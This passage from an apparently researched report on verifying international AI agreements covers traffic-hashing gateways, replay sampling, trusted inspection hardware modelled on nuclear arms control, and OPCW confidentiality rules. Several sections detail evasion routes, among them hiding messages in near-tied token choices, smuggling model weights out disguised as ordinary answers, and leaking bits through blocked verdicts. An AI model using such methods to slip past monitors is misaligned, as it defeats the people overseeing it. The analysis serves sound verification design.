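A petabyte is a million gigabytes. The host's drives would cost under 1 per cent of the roughly $3 billion price of 100,000 H100 chips. That excludes servers, electricity and spare copies, but the volume of 1,260 petabytes is also a deliberate overestimate. A token needs only about three bytes, so a host that could rebuild the packaging when challenged would store some 19 petabytes. Hashing 100 packets at a time would cut the inspector's share to two petabytes.

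Cost therefore seems a weak objection. A company may worry more about keeping a year of customers' conversations. It had promised to delete them, and thieves would now have a reason to look for them.

The estimate also covers only a site that answers customers' requests. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data with each other than they send outside. Cankaya's system overview predicts that monitoring training would need either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on its internal networks, and that the taps would probably have to record random samples because of the volume of data.

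### A specification without a prototype

Cankaya and colleagues published the gateway design in April 2026 and call it "conceptual for now". Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, but they expect a 100,000-chip site to send up to 40 gigabytes a second, about 8,000 times as much. Nobody had announced a prototype of the complete device by early December 2026.

Most of the parts exist separately. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 network devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, and researchers have built equipment that removes hidden messages from traffic at 100 gigabits a second. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, the engineering firm Amodo has prototyped a limit on the speed of links between chips, which is a simpler way of controlling the same cables. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in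 a few months with one AI server, one gateway and one checking server. This would test whether the parts work together, but it would provide much less evidence about whether the system could withstand a government trying to defeat it.

### How many records to challenge

The facility needs to replay only a small sample. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector challenges k of them at random,

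detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The calculation is the same as for sampling chips. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 challenges have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, even if the site has produced quadrillions of records. If each challenge covers 150 tokens, one chip at the assumed speed could regenerate all the challenged text in about four minutes, although the facility would also have to process the requests and any earlier parts of the answers.

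As with chips, the formula assumes that the host can't predict which records the inspector will choose or exempt any from selection, and that the facility detects every false record.

A more important assumption is that false records make up a noticeable share of the total. That is likely if a host persistently uses a secret model to answer customers, because every answer would fail the replay. But a host could instead train a secret model and send it out once, disguised as ordinary answers. A one-terabyte model would be less than a millionth of the 1,260 petabytes that leave the site in a year, and the inspector would need about 3.8 million challenges for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. That may still be practical, since Cankaya's system overview projects that an automated facility would screen millions of pieces of work a day.

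Further challenges won't help if the model never passes through the gateway, and a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their design works only if the gateway is the sole way out, which guards and searches would have to ensure.

Inspectors can depend less on the gateway if they account for the chips' time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest that a host keep a register of what its chips did, have parts of it replayed, and then show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. A site with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If the checks confirmed 2.3 million of them, the remaining 100,000 would equal about 4,200 chips working full time, enough to complete the 1.6 × 10²⁵-operation training run in the earlier example in about three and a half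 months. The accounting therefore has to be accurate to within a few per cent, but Kimpson and colleagues' best combination of power readings and replay left 5.9 per cent uncertain.

### What other versions would expose

Baker and colleagues would put network taps further inside the site to intercept the data that chips send one another. The taps, or computers connected to them, would check that data for differences from the declared work. These taps would give better evidence of training than a tap on the outside link, because chips have to exchange data while they train. But they would also capture far more of the model's inner workings, and the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. For replay, Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that both sides physically secure, though they list building them among the unsolved research problems.

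Harack and colleagues use the broader idea of a digital perimeter, a boundary that no data can cross without the inspector noticing. They describe three basic ways to make one and suggest combining two of them.

- The site could have no outside connection at all. Couriers would carry encrypted files in and out, and deliver the keys separately.
- Network equipment could hash everything that crosses the boundary, much as in Cankaya and colleagues' design. Groups of chips inside could have boundaries of their own, so that a smuggled file would leave traces in more than one place.
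- Equipment at the boundary could encrypt everything that leaves with one key from each side. The host could not use a newly trained model until the checks were finished and the inspector released its key.

The double encryption gives the inspector much more power than a hash does. A host that failed a check could lose the use of a model that had taken months of computing to produce, and an inspector from a rival government might find reasons to delay. Double encryption would also suit a chatbot poorly, because customers expect an answer within seconds.

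Harack and colleagues caution that even an inspector who saw everything crossing the boundary would not fully know what it meant. They therefore propose replaying the work in a data centre on neutral territory, which both sides would build and guard together. This data centre would delete the host's data afterwards.

| Version | Where the host's data go for checking | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
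| Cankaya and colleagues | A separate facility | How much traffic the site handles, plus any records short enough to guess |
| Cankaya's system overview | A sealed room on the host's own site | The same, plus the kind of work if the host chooses to label its hashes |
| Baker and colleagues | A small cluster that both sides secure | The model's internal calculations, if the taps or the cluster leak |
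| Harack and colleagues | A neutral data centre | Model weights, code and customers' data, if anyone breaks in or intercepts them on the way |

The version that puts a sealed room on the host's site exposes the least, because confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The optional labels are a reasonable trade. An inspector who knows which hashes cover a large file and which cover a chatbot's answer can choose better challenges, and the facility can check that the labels are true.

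### Computations that do not repeat exactly

Replay works best if the same model gives the same answer twice, but on AI chips it often doesn't. The chips round the result of every addition, so the order matters. Suppose a chip kept only three digits. If it added 0.4 to 100 and then added another 0.4, it would round down to 100 each time. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round up to 101. A chip may change the order depending on how many other requests it is handling. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, they can change which one the model picks.

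One solution is to accept small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does this for customers who pay a company to adjust or run a model they are not allowed to see. Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the records. The customer's check then recomputes the numbers and accepts them if

size of the difference ÷ size of the recorded result ≤ τ,

where the tolerance τ depends on how precisely the chips calculate. The method can also check training in pieces. The company records the state of the model at the start and end of each piece, so several secure computers can replay different pieces at the same time.

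A cheating host can exploit any tolerance. If the facility must accept either of two nearly tied tokens, the host can encode a hidden message in its choices between them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this method could leak about 0.1 bits per token. On a site with 200,000 chips, that comes to 40 megabits a second in the worst case, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Every record would pass its replay, so more challenges would not expose the leak. They consider this by far the largest gap in their design.

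The better solution is to make the computation repeat exactly. Cankaya and colleagues report that this is already possible when the chips, software and grouping of requests are identical. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software for one of its leading models that gives the same result however the requests are grouped, apparently with little loss of speed. The release is good evidence that a large developer can run a model this way. Such software also helps with secrecy, because the facility can replay one customer's request without the others that the chips handled at the same time. An agreement would still have to get every host to run its models this way, and the facility would need either the same kind of chip as the host or software that imitates it exactly.

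### Military records

A defence ministry may refuse to put its records into any facility that a rival helped to build. Under the rules in Cankaya's system overview, a missing record counts as a failure, so a host could not leave out the records it wanted to keep secret. An exemption for military records would again give the host a place to hide a forbidden training run.

Harack and colleagues suggest a compromise for military clusters, though they call it highly speculative. The host would build a small data centre inside a shipping container. Both sides would inspect it at a shared facility and seal it, and the host would then move it to a secret location. From there it would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it and that its chips were being used within the rules. Each repair might require returning the container to the shared facility.

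The container's sensors might also give away its position. An inspector could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse, see exactly when the sensors registered it, and repeat this from other places to work out where the container was. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder.

Even with such protection, Harack and colleagues doubt that states would agree to have military records checked byte by byte. They suggest that summary figures might be enough, or that the containers could be limited to inference while all large-scale development took place at known sites. A low cap on undescribed work, like the one for shared clusters, would be simpler.

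### Guarding the sealed facility

Random challenges protect most customers' data, because only a tiny fraction of their conversations enters the facility. They protect the model much less, because the facility needs all of the weights to replay even one answer, so the weights would be at risk from the first challenge. A neutral data centre that served several countries might hold the best models of each, and would be an obvious target for spies. Harack and colleagues cite research finding that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. Scher and Thiergart call computing equipment that both sides trust "a tall order".

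Cankaya's system overview proposes a small facility, perhaps only three racks, inside the host's data centre. The host, the inspector and a third party would each supply a cluster. All three clusters would receive the same records and replay the same work, and a verdict would leave the facility only if their results agreed. The fast computers that do the replay would not receive the host's claimed answer, so a tampered one could not copy it.

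Stealing a whole model through the verdicts would take far too long. A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so extracting it at one bit per verdict and a million verdicts a day would take about 22,000 years.

The idea behind a better training method is much smaller and might fit on one page, or about 24,000 bits. The inspector's cluster could not send it by falsifying verdicts, because the other clusters would disagree. But it could send the inspector one bit each time it deliberately blocked a verdict. The system overview therefore proposes a limit on blocked verdicts. If the agreement tolerated ten a year, the page would take 2,400 years to leak.

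That calculation covers only what leaves through the official outlet. The inspector's cluster would handle the host's weights and code, and according to the system overview, a leak of even a few bits by radio or sound could matter. Three racks are easier to shield and guard than a whole data centre, though. A host would probably accept a facility on its own site more readily than one abroad, but the inspector would then depend on equipment in a building that the host controls.

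## Building inspection equipment that both sides can trust

A device built by the host might report compliance whatever it measured, and one built by the inspector might record or transmit secrets, so an AI inspection would need equipment that satisfies both sides. Nuclear engineers have been trying to build such equipment since the late 1980s, but Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that nobody had yet succeeded.

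### Certification and authentication

Engineers use "certification" to mean the host's assurance that equipment leaks no secrets, and "authentication" to mean the inspector's assurance that its readings are true. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) argue in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that either is fairly easy to achieve alone. A sealed metal box that shows one light would satisfy the host, but it would hide the evidence the inspector wants along with the host's secrets. The inspector would like to take the box home and test it for a month, but the host won't let it leave because a box that has measured a warhead may still contain the data.

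The side that handles the device last has an advantage. If the host keeps it overnight after the inspector has checked it, the host's staff could swap in a chip that makes the device show a green light on a hidden command. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes a warning that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". If the inspector has it last, the inspector's engineers could add a tiny transmitter. Only one side can have the last private look, and MacArthur and colleagues expect both to insist on it.

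The host also needs total confidence in the equipment, because it can't take back a leaked warhead design, while the inspector needs only "appropriate" confidence. MacArthur and colleagues think two things reduce this imbalance. Either side can veto the equipment, and the two usually swap roles on the next visit, so a host that abuses its position can expect the same treatment. That expectation would hold between the United States and China, which would both open data centres, but not where the inspecting country has no large clusters of its own.

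MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both governments want the agreement to work. Leaving aside the case where one has decided to cheat is a large omission, since inspections exist mainly to catch such a government.

### Designing the device together

Ten of the 14 design principles that MacArthur and colleagues list matter to both the host's and the inspector's engineers. Both sides want few parts, complete documentation and no "black boxes", meaning components that only one side understands. The host cares more about making sure that a breakdown releases no secrets, while the inspector cares more about signs of tampering, because the device stands in the host's building.

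Britain and Norway's information barrier is the best-known trial of joint design. Their engineers used ordinary commercial parts and wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code. Ada is fairly easy to read but needs another program, a compiler, to translate it for the chip. Assembly code is harder to follow but much closer to what the chip does. Norway and the United Kingdom say the engineers wanted to find out which version would be easier to authenticate.

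The device worked on plutonium in a laboratory, which shows that two countries can design one together even if they cannot discuss weapon secrets. But at a workshop in London in 2011, experts from the United States and 12 states without nuclear weapons widely accepted that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development. The weaknesses that Reistad and colleagues later found were in an algorithm that both countries had approved. Joint design makes it harder for one side to hide a trick, but both can still make the same mistake.

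Nor does an agreed design guarantee that the box in the room was built to it. The inspector still has to check the hardware.

### Picking copies at random

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way round the fight over the last look.

1. The two sides build several identical copies of the device.
2. The host privately certifies every copy.
3. The inspector picks one copy for the measurement and others to take home and dismantle.
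4. Both sides seal the remaining copies and keep them as spares.
5. They test the chosen copy together, then use it.

The host is the last to examine every copy in private, but it doesn't know which one the inspector will use. The inspector may never open the copy that measures the warhead, but can learn about it from the others.

Suppose there are ten copies, the host has doctored d of them, and the inspector dismantles five. The chance of finding at least one doctored copy is

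1 − (10 − d)/10 × (9 − d)/9 × (8 − d)/8 × (7 − d)/7 × (6 − d)/6.

If the host doctors one copy, the inspector has a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. The host's chance of cheating successfully is much lower than 50 per cent, because the inspector would also have to pick that copy for the measurement.

| Doctored copies out of ten | Inspector finds at least one | Inspector uses a doctored copy and finds none |
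|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 2 | 78 per cent | 8.9 per cent |
| 3 | 92 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 4 | 98 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| 5 | 99.6 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| 6 or more | Always | Never |

A cheating host therefore does best to doctor a single copy, which has a one in ten chance of going into use and a five in ten chance of being caught. Dismantling nine copies instead of five would raise the chance of catching it to nine in ten, but the chance of it going into use would still be one in ten. To reduce that chance, the two sides have to build more copies, and with 100 copies it would be one in 100.

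These odds depend on the inspector recognising a doctored copy. If the inspector misses the change half the time, the chance of finding a single doctored copy falls from 50 to 25 per cent. The method is weakest when every copy has the same flaw. If a chip supplier put a hidden circuit in all ten, the copies would all match, and an inspector who missed the circuit in one would probably miss it in the other four.

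In the 2010 rehearsal at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, the host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment but agreed to random selection, according to a presentation by the UK government (2012). This suggests that people who guard nuclear weapons can accept random selection. The exercise was only a familiarisation visit, though, so it did not test whether the method would catch a doctored device. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the practical side of random selection is poorly understood and could become expensive. The host has to guard the certified copies until the inspection, and the inspector has to watch the selected copies from the moment of selection.

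The joint test in step 5 is also difficult with warheads. The obvious way to test a detector is to have it measure an unknown sample, but that would require several kilograms of plutonium in the host's own building, and the host would know which sample was in the machine. MacArthur and colleagues suggest using a generator that imitates the detector's electrical pulses, which would test all the equipment except the detector itself.

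### Seals and enclosures

Inspections need a way to show that nobody has touched the device between its selection and the measurement. A seal is a tag or wire that is hard to copy or to replace unnoticed. It lets inspectors see afterwards that somebody has opened a box, though it doesn't stop anyone from doing so.

A seal on a container is useful only if the container cannot be opened some other way, such as by unscrewing its base. In the 2010 exercise, the Norwegian inspectors were able to try out seals on the container, but they could not judge how well the seals would work because its construction was secret. Hosts may have good reason for such secrecy, so seals may work better on equipment that the two sides have designed together than on objects that belong to the host.

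An enclosure can also respond to tampering. The maker wraps the electronics in a cover full of fine wires, and a circuit inside keeps measuring them. Drilling through the cover changes the measurement, and the circuit then erases its secret keys.

At least one company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite its website (Happel, 2026) as an example of the approach. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that the firm's product prevents even "nanometer modifications" to AI chips, so that nobody can extract model weights or disable monitoring features. This is the company's own claim, and only hostile testing could show whether an enclosure would withstand an attack by a government laboratory. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved research problems.

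Inspection equipment may not need to be tamper-proof. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the right standard for AI hardware is that tampering leaves evidence, as in IAEA inspections. This is reasonable for authentication, because an inspector who finds a broken seal can reject the result and demand an explanation. It is less reassuring for certification, because a spy may already have opened the box and copied a model's weights by the time the host finds the broken seal.

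Repairs are a more ordinary problem. From Meta's published experience, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours that a chip runs. A site with 100,000 chips would therefore have

100,000 × 24 ÷ 50,000 = 48 failures a day.

If each repair meant opening a sealed server, technicians would break about 17,500 seals a year, and each time they would have a chance to tamper. Sealing the inspectors' own equipment rather than the host's servers would be more practical, because that equipment consists of far fewer and simpler boxes.

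### A computer simple enough to check

Kütt and Glaser run their information barrier on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, because such a simple device leaves little room to hide anything. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, the tiny switches a chip uses to compute, while modern processors have billions.

They argue that such an old chip can be trusted because it has so little power that hiding a program in it would be extremely difficult, and because nobody in the 1970s could have planned a trap for a warhead inspection that had not yet been designed. Hobbyists have also photographed the chip, drawn its complete circuit and built a large working replica from separate transistors, so inspectors have something to compare it with.

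Earlier barriers were more complicated. One American device ran Windows XP, and the Princeton group's previous version ran Linux on a processor more than 800 times as fast as the Apple's. The software for the Apple takes up about 4,000 bytes, roughly as much as two pages of text.

Kütt and Glaser connected the computer to a standard gamma-ray detector and gave it a template check. The computer sorts 262,144 gamma rays into 12 energy bands, which takes two or three minutes at the expected rate. It then calculates

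χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the number of counts in band i from the object and Tᵢ is the number in the template. A larger total means a worse match. They made 150 measurements of a cobalt source that matched the template and 150 of the same source with a little radioactive caesium added. The scores of the two groups did not overlap, and a pass mark of 100 separated them completely.

A very old computer can do the calculation, but Kütt and Glaser tested theirs with small laboratory sources, and nobody was trying to cheat. The detector and the board that turns its pulses into numbers also need checking, and the high-voltage supply was a ready-made commercial module. Since a factory still makes the 6502, someone could put a modern chip in an old-looking case. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to detect this, such as X-raying the chip or confirming its age.

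The analogue circuit that Kowitt and colleagues built takes the same idea further.

### Why nobody can check an AI chip this way

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. A person checking one transistor a second would need about 2,500 years to finish it, compared with 71 minutes for the 6502. Machines can scan chips much faster, but Baker and colleagues list the comparison of a scanned chip with its design as another unsolved research problem.

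*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to make sure, from design to manufacture, that a chip is what its maker claims. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues, who rely on the survey, take this conclusion to cover attacks by highly capable adversaries, such as states.

- A chip designer often buys ready-made sections of circuit from other companies, and one of those could contain a hidden function.
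- A factory could change the chemical treatment of a few transistors so that they misbehave, although the wiring looks correct.
- Someone could replace the piece of silicon inside the chip's package.

An operator can't repair any of these with a software update once the chip is installed.

Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several techniques, with the strictest checks for the chips whose sabotage would do the most damage. They also suggest having neutral bodies carry out the checks and giving manufacturers ways to share data without exposing trade secrets. For an AI agreement, this would mean checking the few chips in the inspection equipment far more thoroughly than the hundred thousand chips that equipment monitors. But a state without advanced chip factories would still depend on chips made in other countries, possibly including the rival it is inspecting.

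Dismantling samples would help less than it does with simpler devices. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on security for blockchain applications, assumes that any thorough check destroys the chip. If so, inspectors could check only a sample, and a flaw introduced at the factory might be in every chip they opened.

Inspection equipment built into the AI chip would still have to be checked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design that would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip to limit how much computation the chip can do. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, at most about nine times as many as the 6502 processor, so engineers could study its design thoroughly. But an inspector would have to confirm that every block was present and working among billions of other transistors, and the blocks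 would have no protective cover around them.

### Watching the fibre instead of trusting the chip

Cankaya and colleagues describe a gateway that hashes the traffic entering and leaving a site. It contains processors from both sides, so neither has to rely only on the other's chips, and each side watches what the other's processors send.

A passive optical splitter makes this possible. It is a small glass component in which light enters through one fibre and leaves through two. It has no electronics or software, so there is nothing to reprogram.

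1. The inspector's processor computes the hashes and sends them down a fibre.
2. A splitter gives the host a copy. The host has the same traffic, so it can compute what each hash should be and notice any extra bit.
3. The inspector's processor might still signal through tiny delays between hashes, so a device that belongs to the host sends them on at regular intervals.
4. The host's device might alter the hashes, so another splitter after it lets the inspector's processor check that they have not changed.
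5. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, prevent the host from using its copy of the signal to interfere with the inspector's.

Neither side has to trust the other's processor. The two sides also produce the gateway's random numbers together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If the host picks 1011 and the inspector picks 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side chooses at random, the other can't control the outcome.

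A glass splitter seems a better foundation than a trusted chip because it is much easier to check. But it only shows what travels along the fibre. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that hardware might also communicate by radio, through the power line or by heat. Inspectors would have to look for such signals in a building that the host controls.

The problem of the last look arises again when the equipment leaves the site. The inspector's processor handles readable traffic and could store some of it. A careful host would destroy the processor before it left, but that would also destroy any sign that the host had tampered with it. Random selection could help by letting the inspector take home copies that had never handled any traffic.

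### What would work in a data centre

Old processors are suitable for inspecting warheads because radiation detectors produce little data. The Apple needs about 50 millionths of a second to record one gamma ray, so it can record at most 20,000 a second. Some measurements at a data centre would produce data more slowly than this, and others much faster.

| Measurement | Amount of data | Could the Apple keep up? |
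|---|---|---|
| Power use of a whole site | 2 readings a second | Easily |
| Current in one chip's cable, reduced version | About 39,000 readings a second | No, by a factor of two |
| Current in one chip's cable, as Kimpson recorded it | 200,000 readings a second | No, by a factor of ten |
| All traffic leaving a 100,000-chip site | 40 gigabytes a second | No, by a factor of about two million |

The site's power meter is therefore the best candidate for simple hardware. Five minutes of readings would be only 600 numbers, though nobody has shown that such an old processor could also analyze them to detect training. A somewhat faster chip, such as the one in the British-Norwegian barrier, might record the current in a single cable. Monitoring network traffic requires modern processors, and so does replay, because the inspectors have to run the host's model.

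Splitters suit network traffic because two uncompromised computers always compute the same hash from the same traffic, so any difference is suspicious. Electrical current readings contain random noise, and even two uncompromised sensors on the same cable would give slightly different results. A compromised sensor could hide a message in that difference, so the raw readings should stay behind an information barrier.

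Random selection works with any hardware, but a data centre would need many more copies. Suppose inspectors put one sensor on each of the 1,389 racks that hold 100,000 chips. A host that wanted to hide training on 1,000 chips would need to doctor only 14 sensors. Assigning the sensors to racks at random would not prevent this, because the host could wait to see where the doctored ones went and run the training there. If the two sides built 1,750 sensors and the inspectors dismantled 60, the inspectors would have only a 39 per cent chance of finding a doctored one. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, they would have to dismantle about 340, leaving just enough for every rack. That may be affordable for a simple current sensor, but not for a device that contains an expensive processor.

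Testing is the only part that is clearly easier than with warheads, because it doesn't require plutonium. Kimpson recommends testing a training detector regularly, and a small training run on harmless data might be enough for this. Inspectors could also use a wire inside the sensor, much like MacArthur and colleagues' pulse generator, to play a recorded training signal at times the host can't predict. To test a gateway, they could send it known traffic and check the hashes.

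Little of this equipment exists yet. Amodo Design, the engineering firm that prototyped a speed limit for links between chips, has also tried out a memory wipe. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* mentions this work but gives no results. In such a wipe, inspectors fill a computer's memory with random data and then ask for all of it back. If the computer returns everything, it had no room left for a hidden program or a stolen model. This would let inspectors clear a machine without trusting its software, but they would still have to make sure it had no memory they didn't know about.

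## Handling findings, refusals and leaks after a visit

Even if the equipment leaks nothing, inspectors go home with notes and memories. An agreement has to specify who may read the notes, what happens if they leak, and what to conclude when a host refuses access or a detector raises an alarm that nobody can explain. The OPCW has detailed rules on the first two points, but for the third there are mostly proposals.

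### What leaves the site and who may read it

Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017), information includes almost anything an inspector takes away, such as samples or dust on clothing. A host can ask inspectors to change their clothes before leaving. If cleaning an instrument is not enough, the host may keep the part that holds the data or, as a last resort, the whole instrument. At a data centre, the same rule could apply to a laptop or a current sensor.

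The inspectors list what they want to take and give the host a copy of the list. Anything not on the list is presumed irrelevant, and the inspectors must return it or destroy it while the host watches. Their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The host can object that a fact is irrelevant, but if the inspectors still disagree after full consultation, the fact stays in their preliminary findings. This prevents the host from removing evidence against itself by calling it a trade secret.

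The policy has three levels of confidential information. The OPCW has no rules for AI, so the last column below only suggests how an AI agreement might use these levels.

| Level | Harm if it got out | Examples from chemical inspections | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some | General reports on results | Locations of declared sites |
| Protected | Substantial | Facility agreements and inspection reports | Chip counts and inspection reports |
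| Highly Protected | Serious | Samples, process diagrams and customer lists | Power recordings, network plans and customers' names |

The host chooses the classification level of whatever it supplies, and inspectors treat unlabelled secrets as Highly Protected. OPCW staff of any rank may read a file only if their work requires it, and a log records who opened it and when. Where possible, files carry a code in place of the site's name. The OPCW notifies the host at least 30 days before one of its employees gains access to the host's secrets. The most sensitive papers, such as floor plans, can stay in a locked cabinet at the site.

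OPCW classifications do not expire unless the host sets a date, and the organisation needs the host's written consent to lift them. That protects a secret only while the files are secure, so deletion is safer. Baker and colleagues suggest a storage period of perhaps only days for the prompts and training data that a replay would need, especially when checks find no discrepancies. Inspectors could also pick hashes at random and have the host keep only the matching records. But a host can't produce deleted records if a dispute starts later, so an alarm should stop all deletion at that site until somebody has explained its cause.

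### When confidential information gets out

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, but the ban on disclosure in the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* has no end date. Any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, even an accidental one that does no harm.

If a state alleges a breach, the OPCW's director-general must investigate. He can suspend a suspect in the meantime, and must report on progress if the investigation takes more than three months. Former employees can lose money from their OPCW savings fund. In serious cases, the director-general can lift a person's legal immunity so that a national court can hear the case.

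Disputes between a state and the OPCW go to a Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of five regions. The commission tries mediation first, and its recommendations are not binding, though two states in a dispute can agree to accept its ruling. The treaty also frees the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a secret would have to seek compensation elsewhere. AI companies would probably find that hard to accept, because nobody can take back stolen model weights.

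The OPCW's best-known breach of confidentiality exposed its own findings rather than a company's secrets. In March 2019, the organisation concluded that someone had probably used a chemical containing chlorine in an attack on Douma, Syria. Two months later, a website published an internal engineering assessment of two cylinders found after the attack, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). Syria and Russia said rebels had staged the attack, and their supporters praised the two former inspectors involved in the leaks as whistleblowers.

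The investigators interviewed 29 witnesses, but the two men declined to take part. In February 2020, the OPCW called the breaches "deliberate and premeditated", according to *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*. The inquiry found that one man had written a personal document from incomplete information. The other had never left the command post in Damascus and kept contacting former colleagues after leaving the OPCW. Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* reported that both might face legal action.

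A former inspector gives the other side in a document that the United Nations (2020) circulated. He maintains that by July 2018 the team seriously doubted that a chemical attack had taken place. He denies being a whistleblower and wants scientists and engineers to resolve the question. In April 2020, Syria sent the OPCW formal questions about the investigation and asked it to publish them.

The inquiry was good evidence about who had broken the rules, but it was unlikely to satisfy people who doubted the Douma findings. The OPCW said that outside investigators had carried it out, but Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, said that she was the senior investigating officer and that two outsiders assisted her. An AI inspectorate could reduce such disputes by letting inspectors attach a dissenting opinion to the confidential report, and by having outsiders lead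 any inquiry into a leak about the inspectorate's own conclusions.

### Spying under cover of inspections in Iraq

A leak by an inspector's own government can do more damage. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It borrowed most of its inspectors from governments and relied on those governments for intelligence and equipment.

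In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked under cover on UNSCOM's teams. That March, the American press reported that the United States had also hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system, without telling the inspectors, to intercept Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM had itself asked for help with eavesdropping to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. It is well established that American intelligence used the inspections for its own purposes, but less clear how much of the eavesdropping went beyond what UNSCOM had asked for.

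Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it, and did not return until November 2002. Iraq had stopped cooperating months before the spying was revealed, and the bombing would have made a quick return unlikely anyway. But the revelations also made it harder to argue that Iraq should let the same organisation back in, because they showed that one of Iraq's main complaints was true.

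The UN replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors directly. UNMOVIC accepted intelligence from governments but did not give them its findings in return.

### Whether a secretariat should filter what states see

Iraq's experience supports putting a secretariat between inspectors and governments. Under the chemical treaty, member states routinely receive one another's declarations and general reports on inspections. If an inspection report contains sensitive details, the secretariat's staff rewrite it in a less sensitive form before sending it to other states, so that a rival can learn that a plant complied without learning how it works.

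*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, would instead have its central body pass everything to the United States and China. The MIRI researchers believe both countries will insist on reaching their own conclusions. This is plausible, since a government that gives up a possible lead in AI is unlikely to rely on somebody else's summary. Its analysts might also notice a pattern that a small secretariat had missed. And when a secretariat filters what it passes on, critics can accuse it of hiding evidence, as they did over Douma.

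Taken literally, though, the rule would cause trouble elsewhere in the draft.

- For training runs above 10²² operations, the host would have to give the central body copies of the model on request. The body would then have to pass them to both governments, although another article promises that countries will not get access to models they did not train.
- If the United States reported a suspected secret site in China, China would receive the report too, and might work out where the information came from.
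- A Chinese whistleblower's report would also reach Beijing. The draft protects whistleblowers' identities, but the details of a report may show who could have written it.

Other countries would get a worse deal. A French company's secrets would go to the US and Chinese governments, but France would have no matching right to see American or Chinese companies' secrets.

Filtering at the point of measurement and sharing the result in full would be better. If both governments have agreed that a sealed device will release only a yes or no, the secretariat can send the answer to both at once and have no power to withhold it. Neither government has to trust an official's judgement about what to leave out. The draft already has something similar for challenge inspections, in which the inspectors would pass on only relevant information. But the sealed device suits routine checks best, because a yes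 or no may not be enough to explain an alarm.

### Judging a refusal

Refusing access is not in itself a breach, and OPCW inspectors must respect a refusal that is within the host's rights. A host can legitimately shroud an item if it has nothing to do with the agreement and the host can still show compliance in another way. Inspectors usually can't check directly whether a shrouded item is unrelated to the agreement, so they have to rely on the host's other evidence of compliance.

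The host has a duty to offer alternatives, and whether an alternative is adequate depends on the claim being checked. Suppose a host refuses to open a room that could hold 1,000 H100 chips, saying it contains military communications equipment. The host instead lets inspectors measure the room's electricity supply, and they find a steady 20 kilowatts. Each chip uses about one kilowatt, so at most about 20 could be running. That rules out a large training run in the room at the time, but the room might still contain 1,000 chips that are switched off.

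Inspectors can ask whether a cheating host could safely have made the same offer. A cheating host with 1,000 idle chips could safely offer a single power reading. It could not safely offer a permanent meter if it planned to use the chips there, or let an inspector look in from the doorway with only the communications equipment covered.

Baker and colleagues describe two ways to treat a host that won't cooperate. Inspectors could presume that it is hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make the refusal a procedural breach. A procedural breach is much easier to establish, because nobody has to prove what the host refused to show. It would be reasonable to find one whenever a host offers no alternative, misses a deadline or tampers with evidence. The MIRI draft has suitable deadlines and would give a government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five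 days to explain, compared with ten days under the chemical treaty.

A single refusal should not be enough to presume a hidden violation. An honest host may have a good reason to reject one alternative to the requested access, but is less likely to have good reasons to reject five.

### From an alarm to a decision

Baker and colleagues suggest five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The inspector can ask for clarification, investigate more closely, use more intrusive methods, demand a pause or impose a partial penalty.

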